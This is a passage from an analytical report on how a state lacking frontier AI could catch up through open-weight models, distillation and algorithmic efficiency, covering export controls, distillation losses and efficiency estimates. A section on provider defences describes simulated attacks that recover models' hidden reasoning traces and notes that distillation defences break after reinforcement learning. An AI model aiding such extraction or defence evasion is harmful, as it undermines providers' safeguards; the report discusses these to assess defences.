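A state that starts from a released model must repeat many of the developer's mistakes, because technical reports mostly describe the choices that worked. The developer's staff also know which promising designs failed, which saves them a great deal of compute on the next model.

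Some releases contain more than the minimum. When Moonshot first announced K3, it did not disclose the model's training data, training methods or even number of active parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It later published a 47-page report and six sets of engineering code with the weights. Two of these sets are demonstrations written by K3, but another is the system in which the model practised its tasks during reinforcement learning, which a state could use for its own training if it supplied the chips.

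The state also doesn't get the next model. Moonshot claims that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training K2, thanks to a new internal design and better training methods and data. K2's weights fit only K2's design, so a state that had downloaded K2 could not have fine-tuned it into K3. It would have had to train a new model from scratch, with the chips and staff that downloading weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

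### Who still releases leading models

The state therefore depends on someone else's decision to publish for its next model. Chinese developers have had good reasons to publish. ChinaTalk argues that openness cost them revenue but won them trust and users around the world. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese government also likes the results. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, giving China a body through which to spread its models or ration them.

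The leading American companies have more to lose. The Manhattan Institute says they keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. It proposes that companies publish capable models on a schedule, after independent safety tests, in exchange for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

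Company policies can also change within months. Meta led open-weight AI with its Llama series, then restructured its AI division and kept its newer models closed, including Muse Spark. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 as well. That promise is of little use to a state until Meta publishes the weights.

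Alibaba has been just as changeable. By April, it had withheld the weights of its best model for the first time. Transpacifica interprets this as a business decision, since DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to release theirs. In August, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. But Alibaba then released its next flagship without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

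Other Chinese developers still release their weights. Moonshot released K3's in July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's in August. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed further open releases in October, according to a state media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain closed. A latecomer that wants the best open weights therefore depends on a few companies, all subject to the Chinese government.

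Developers can also deliberately leave abilities out of a released model. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models. This is a sensible protection against criminals, but it would also make the models less useful to a state that wanted to test its own defences.

### Chinese and American moves to restrict releases

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk lists three triggers: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or use. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that any one of them is enough. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model has reached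 the compute threshold, and only four have reached the parameter threshold. The top-ten trigger could cover almost any model that a latecomer would want.

The draft restricts open releases less than those triggers suggest. It does not cover technology that is already public. Developers who publish new weights would get automatic licences, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes a process in which they register and can then publish. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and paid services. The ministry also promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to its statement in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Diplomatic ties could therefore affect which states get Chinese technology, though it is hard to stop anyone from downloading weights from a public website.

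Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) shows that the licensing rules were still only a proposal in early December. Registration before export, however, has been compulsory since October 16. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so. That seems right, because the government could later make an automatic licence discretionary without setting up a new system, even though it places almost no burden on developers today.

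The United States had not restricted open weights by the end of November. It left American open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Officials have instead discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*), and have threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that distil American models. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Any American licensing of weights would also face the unsettled constitutional question of whether weights count as protected speech, which *A First Amendment Approach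 to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) discusses.

None of these measures can recall a model that is already public. Transpacifica points out that withdrawing one would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. A cautious state can keep its own copy of every leading release for the price of storage.

A downloaded model falls behind as newer ones come out, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored models on the tests that mattered in each period, with the period's best result set at 100. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 86 in July 2024. Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and the old tests soon became too easy to separate the best models. By December DeepSeek V3 had overtaken Llama even on the old tests, scoring 94. A state that had built its services on Llama could have switched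 to DeepSeek's model at modest cost, because developers were still releasing weights. If every leading developer stopped, the state would keep the last model it had downloaded but would have to rely on its own staff and chips for any further progress.

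## Distillation: training a model on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's outputs, is mostly routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A latecomer state would more often need a teacher built by someone else, either a downloaded model or a foreign paid service. The kind of distillation it can use depends on how much of the teacher's output the state can see.

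### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A state that runs the teacher on its own servers can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

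loss = Σ T(w) × ln(T(w) / S(w))

T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, S(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky this morning was" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
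|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.2355 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.3) = −0.0811 |
| clear | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.0693 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | about 0.085 nats |

Single terms can be negative, but the total can't. Training lowers it by making "blue" more likely and the other two words less likely.

Ordinary text contains only the word its writer chose, while the teacher's probabilities also show how likely the alternatives are, for example that "grey" is twice as likely as "clear". Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list this information among several explanations of why distillation works, and add that researchers haven't agreed on one.

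### Training on sampled answers

A paid service normally returns text without the teacher's full probabilities for each token. So the developer can only collect the teacher's answers, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest, as if people had written them.

Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. In the three-word example, the target for "blue" is 0.7 when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. A sampled answer loses those probabilities, because it sets the target to 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for the others.

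| What the developer sees | Push on "blue" | Push on "grey" | Push on "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The teacher wrote "blue" (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| The teacher wrote "grey" (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| The teacher wrote "clear" (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Over many samples, the pushes average the same +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. But any single push is far too large, and 30% of the time it moves "blue" in the wrong direction. Even after 100 samples, the teacher would typically have written "clear" 7 to 13 times, so the developer could still estimate the word's true probability only roughly. In practice a long passage rarely occurs twice, so the student has to average over similar passages instead. Training on sampled answers therefore works, but it needs many more examples.

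The best-known case is the family of small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples selected with R1.

Another weakness of this method is that the student only practises continuing the teacher's text. If it later gets each step of a solution right 99% of the time, a 200-step solution will contain at least one mistake about 87% of the time. After the first mistake, the student is continuing a text unlike anything in its training.

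### Having the teacher grade the student's attempts

The remedy is to let the student write its own attempt and then have the teacher calculate, for every token in it, how likely that token was. Suppose the student wrote "clear" in the example. The teacher gave that word 0.1 and the student gave it 0.2, so the grade is ln(0.1 / 0.2), or −0.69, and training makes the word less likely. "Blue" would have earned +0.34. Averaging over everything the student might write, with the sign reversed, gives

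loss = Σ S(w) × ln(S(w) / T(w))

which is about 0.092 nats in the example. This is the same divergence with the two models swapped, and the swap changes what the student learns. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities penalises a student for leaving out anything the teacher might have written. Weighting by the student's own penalises it for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

Developers often combine this with training on sampled answers. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student first learned from 20,000 solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then made four attempts at each of 50,000 other problems, and the teacher graded every token of the 200,000 attempts.

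Teacher grading suits a downloaded teacher because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. But *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* observes that a teacher very similar to the student has little new to offer, while a very different one often gives guidance the student can't use. Most successful cases have therefore stayed within one model family. A state that downloads a Chinese teacher may need a student from the same developer, which would make the resulting model less independent. The paper proposes mixing the teacher's grades with ordinary reinforcement learning to get around this restriction.

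### Who pays for the search

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because a model has to find good solutions by trial and error. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from its V3 base model, without any worked examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

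Many attempts in such a run teach the model nothing. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The model learns to favour attempts with a positive advantage. If the reward depends only on correctness and all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt has a positive advantage. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶). A teacher's worked solution would show the model a successful approach immediately.

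Distillation saves compute because the teacher's owner has already run this search, including the attempts that failed. Suppose R1's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens in all. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of thumb for training compute. Sixty-four chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about eight hours. Generating that much text with a teacher would cost $60,000 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, if the terms of service allowed such use.

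The $60,000 doesn't get the state a good base model, which it still has to pretrain or download. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes pretraining on 36 trillion tokens, which for a 32-billion-parameter model means about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 9,000 times as many as the distillation. This cheap form of distillation does replace much of the reinforcement learning, which has become a much larger part of training. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

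### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether small models could perform as well without training on a stronger model's answers. It applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled version of the same base performed better. DeepSeek's other attempts to train small models directly also produced models that performed worse than its distilled ones.

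Alibaba reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3. It trained its smaller models first on larger models' answers and then with teacher grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's comparison, teacher grading took 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. It attributes the tenfold saving to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning gives one mark for a whole attempt of perhaps 10,000 tokens, while teacher grading marks every token. Many of those marks are for trivial words, so the real advantage is smaller than 10,000 to one, as the tenfold saving shows. The 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, but a latecomer could download a teacher instead of training one.

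A newer comparison favored reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B by their average score on three mathematics tests. The best model trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.6%, and the one distilled from R1 scored 91.4%. A third model, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored only 85.1%, probably because its practice questions were too easy. How well reinforcement learning works therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, and DeepSeek's recipe for small models in 2025 may not have been a good one. The two-point lead is also weak evidence about harder problems, because both models scored above 90% on these tests.

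*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning is better at raising the chance that a model solves a problem in a single attempt, while distillation is more efficient at widening the range of problems it can solve given several attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. If the model's chance is zero, more attempts won't help. Distillation can turn some of those zeros into small chances, and the range of problems the student can then solve limits how far later reinforcement learning can improve it.

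That explanation seems right, and it means a latecomer should use both methods in sequence. But all these comparisons used students of 32 billion parameters or fewer, under a third of the 104 billion that Kimi K3 uses for each token. It is unclear how much distillation would improve a student of K3's size.

### When a teacher also saves pretraining

The teacher can also supply probabilities during pretraining, when the student is learning to predict ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues studied this using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size and training of both models and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1%.

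In a simplified form, their accounting for the cost of distillation is

compute ≈ 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

Nₛ and Nₜ are the parameters of the student and teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the tokens each trains on. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to calculate its probabilities, and training the teacher. For a student with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion, the terms are 6 × 10²², 2 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A state that uses someone else's teacher doesn't have to train it, so it needs about 4% of the total compute.

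But most of its compute goes to running the teacher. The same compute would train the student on 4.3 trillion tokens of ordinary text without a teacher, and that might produce a better model. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up once the student has enough tokens or compute, although larger students benefit from a teacher for longer. Distillation is more efficient only below that point, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to train the student directly.

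A latecomer with few chips, a downloaded teacher model and little clean text in its own language meets both conditions. It is still unknown whether the same formula holds for models hundreds of times larger, or for reasoning rather than predicting the text of web pages.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

If a teacher model solves a competition problem and returns only the number 204, the student model has one number to copy and no indication of how to find it, so it may memorise the answer. A reasoning trace gives the student thousands of small steps to predict, including how the teacher detected a mistake and what it tried next. A developer can still use bare answers as an answer key for reinforcement learning, but then it has to use its own compute to search for solutions.

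The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling reasoning traces "the most valuable kind of data" for anyone trying to copy its Claude models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much these traces add, using two students that started from the same pretrained model. One saw the teacher's exact traces, while the other saw only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the teacher's work consisted of programming and defensive cyber tasks. After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less compute.

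Exact traces help, but a student model can learn a lot from summaries. The company that ran this internal study has an interest in keeping its traces private, so this mixed result is more persuasive than a clearly favorable one would have been.

A weaker model can write more useful training traces than a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explain solutions, and students trained on its explanations outperformed students trained on traces from far larger models. The method also worked for students larger than the teacher. A state with a good collection of solved problems may therefore gain more by training a small teacher to explain them than by seeking access to the best foreign model.

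### Why the early imitations disappointed

In 2023 many researchers thought that distilling a competitor's model was close to worthless. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge, and the paper recommended building better base models instead.

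Developers now pretrain student models on more data, which gives distillation far more knowledge to draw on. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives twice as many pretraining tokens as for the previous Qwen generation. Teacher models now produce long reasoning traces, and developers can automatically check answers in mathematics and programming before training on them. According to Hindustan Times, one small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. The test has numerical answers, so a confident style would not have raised the score.

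The 2023 result still applies to facts. A few hundred thousand solutions to mathematics problems won't teach a student model Kenyan tax law, so a state that needs such knowledge in its model has to supply text that contains it.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student trained only to match one teacher's probabilities has the lowest loss when it copies the teacher exactly, so if the teacher gets a question wrong 20% of the time, the ideal student does too. A small student may not be able to copy the teacher that closely. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. The strongest available teacher therefore may not be the best choice for a state training a small model.

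A student can outperform its teacher when its training includes information from another source. Checking which of the teacher's answers are correct is enough. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. With eight attempts at each problem, it will produce at least one correct solution 94% of the time. A student trained only on the correct solutions may then solve more than 30% of these problems on its first attempt.

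Using several teachers can also produce a student with a higher average score than any one of them. If one teacher scores 80% in mathematics and 50% in programming, and another has the opposite scores, each averages 65%. A student that learned mathematics from the first and programming from the second could in the best case average 80%, without beating either teacher at its stronger subject.

Further reinforcement learning is the more promising way for a model to surpass its teacher, because an automatic checker can reward solutions that the teacher never found. The state would have to provide the chips for this training. It could also have a model teach itself. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* describes experiments in which a model that could see a problem's solution graded attempts by a copy of itself that couldn't. The method matched or beat reinforcement learning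 while generating far fewer tokens, but it requires a supply of solved problems.

Published cases of student models outperforming their teachers tend to be narrow. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a new training method enabled a 0.6-billion-parameter student to outscore its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With ordinary teacher grading, the same student's score collapsed halfway through training and never reached the teacher's 64.5%. Some of Busbridge's student models also predicted web text better than their teachers did.

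A follower can also surpass its teacher model much more easily than it can surpass the frontier, because the leader keeps improving while the follower collects answers and trains on them. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has given up distillation partly for this reason. According to Hindustan Times, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leaders. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind because it had given up the technique. Distillation therefore improves a state's chance of producing a near-frontier model much more than its chance of leading.

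### How providers can narrow the route

The owner of a closed model can hide its reasoning traces and show customers a summary or nothing at all. OpenAI has added new safeguards against attempts to recover these traces. When it simulated such attacks, they recovered the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDiario reports that the success rate for recovering the reasoning behind a current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. A determined competitor may try attacks that OpenAI did not simulate.

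Providers also ban accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands every week. Anthropic checks the identity of some customers more strictly and, since September, has charged for certain blocked requests. A ban has little effect if the customer can return under another name, so the speed of detection matters as much as the number of bans.

The surest defence is to withhold the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A company could go further by keeping its best model for internal use and selling only a weaker one. This would leave everyone else with a worse teacher, but the company would give up the revenue that pays for its next model.

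On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new safeguards had made the amount of reasoning that distillers collect "10 to 100 times lower" (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). A competitor that had needed a month to gather the 4 billion tokens in the earlier example would now need between ten months and eight years, and the teacher model would be out of date before the competitor finished.

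The figure comes from Anthropic, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited it. It also covers only Anthropic's platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic concedes that the new system hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt, and that the measures may not last. They could also cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, and the company's stated false-positive rate of under 0.1% could still mean hundreds of blocked requests for every million legitimate ones.

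Competitors can still learn a lot after a 99% cut in reasoning tokens. OpenAI's study found that a student model trained on ordinary answers and summaries could match or outperform one trained on exact traces, after further training with modest compute. Providers can try to make those visible outputs less useful for training, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* finds that later reinforcement learning easily undoes such protection.

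None of these defences applies to open-weight models, because whoever runs a downloaded model can see everything it writes, including its traces. A latecomer state that loses access to closed teachers can use the best open-weight model instead, but it then starts as far behind the frontier as that model is. If the teacher is four to eight months behind and the state takes three months to collect answers and train, a student as good as its teacher will be seven to eleven months behind when it is finished, which is still just near-frontier. Private tests suggest that the teacher's lag is eight to ten months. In that case the student would be eleven to thirteen months behind, and the state would probably miss the near-frontier threshold unless it could improve the student with its own reinforcement learning.

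## Algorithmic efficiency: falling compute needs and a moving frontier

A state that wants to go beyond its teacher model has to train with its own chips. How far those chips take it depends on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers express a gain in efficiency as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the developer is as well off as if it had three times the compute and the old method. That is the idea behind effective compute:

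effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

A training run that uses 10²⁵ operations and methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations by last year's standard. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that took about as much compute to train but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam. The comparison works out to an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

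*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. The computing power per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4. Better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. A state under export controls may miss the gain from cheaper chips, but it can adopt a published algorithm without buying anything.

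Cheaper use is separate from cheaper training, because a state pays for use after the training is over. Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* that the price per token for a given capability has been falling about 82-fold a year. But newer models generate many more tokens per answer. A study he cites found that the price of a given benchmark result fell only 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after adjusting for competition and cheaper chips.

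### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. The paper assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, and finds the growth rates that best fit hundreds of past models. If both counted for 1.73 times as much after a year, reaching the same error would take a third of the compute, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The paper estimated that compute efficiency grew about 3x a year, and Epoch AI now gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 1.5x to 64x. The calculation assumes that all laboratories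 have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, a critic has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability directly. They assumed

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute adds when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes built to one recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year. The Llama 2 family alone would give 4x and the Llama 3.1 family 20x. With the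 statistical uncertainty added, the range is 1x to 50x, which is a lot of weight to put on twelve models from one company.

Scher's method is simpler. For each score on Artificial Analysis's index, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across scores was 16x a year, and an average with his own weights was about 60x.

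The individual results ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. One reason is that the first model to reach a score may have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with an estimated tenth of the compute, though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the better number to use. The same commenter thought the method unreliable but still forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold over the following year, while Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

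In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5x a year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
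|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5x | Not stated |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI | One author's best guess for all training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Scher | Least compute to reach a level already reached | 16x or 60x; own guess 20x | 2x–200x |

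Much of the spread in estimates arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Most of the others try to measure how much improved methods add at the frontier. Catch-up should be faster, because a follower knows the goal is reachable, often has a published recipe and can train on the leader's outputs.

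Scher checked his result against two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that compute needs fell about 40x a year. But Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the answers of larger ones, and this figure leaves out the larger models' compute. A rate of 16x or 60x therefore already includes distillation, and a state that added a separate gain from distillation would count it twice.

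Estimates of progress also depend on the target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes progress in methods look small, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A hard target makes progress look enormous, because early models might never have reached it. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that all give 3x to 4x a year, but one measures pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one is based on the prices of running models.

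### Gains that need a large training run

All these estimates assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by retraining small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of those inventions individually saved less than half the compute. Together they made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

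The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, but the gains from the smaller inventions made since 2017 showed no such growth.

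Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | About 3,360x |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. In a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be only about 20x. Averaged over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the gain is 2.1x a year for the large run and 1.3x a year for the small one.

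The evidence for the large number is thin. The LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better training text, reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. Still, the basic finding is plausible because the transformer's growing advantage appears within the measured range.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations the same way. Compute-independent innovations help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They class the transformer (a gain of 20x to 50x) and the mixture-of-experts design (about 7x) as compute-dependent, and more modest improvements, such as a better way of encoding word order, as compute-independent. When they trained small models at two sizes, the compute-independent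 innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones.

That last result shows a trend in the right direction but doesn't establish a large-scale benefit, and the two papers' estimates differ for individual inventions. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with only a 2x efficiency gain. But both papers report modest gains for a developer with very little compute.

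At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one modern chip completes 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds. The 500 chips that a state might use to continue a model's pretraining would complete about 5 × 10²³ in a month, roughly forty times the 2023 run in the table. Even a state with a modest data centre is therefore well above the scale at which transformers become advantageous, and because the design is public, it gets nearly all of that gain for free.

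Future gains are less certain. If most measured progress came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs, a state whose compute stays flat won't get a 3x efficiency gain each year just by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which appear to improve by 63% a year as runs get larger when compared with LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

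A state with little compute is also badly placed to discover the next compute-dependent invention. If its researchers tried such an idea on a small model, they would probably see it fail and drop it. The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint. A follower can avoid both mistakes if the leaders publish what worked. Otherwise, it has to pay for large experiments itself. Because compute-dependent ideas need large experiments, chip controls or a treaty limit on training compute would slow progress on them much more than other algorithmic progress.

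Better training text may be the exception. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers' gains came mainly from replacing raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training old and new model designs on old and new text. The old text was a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the new text came from a much larger, filtered 2025 collection. Changing the text made more difference than changing the design, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on designs mattered much less.

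If they are right about the text, latecomers benefit because the 2025 collection is free to download, though a state whose language hardly appears in it benefits less. The size of the gain is in dispute. One well-known open collection is claimed to improve efficiency tenfold, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

### How the same gain helps both sides

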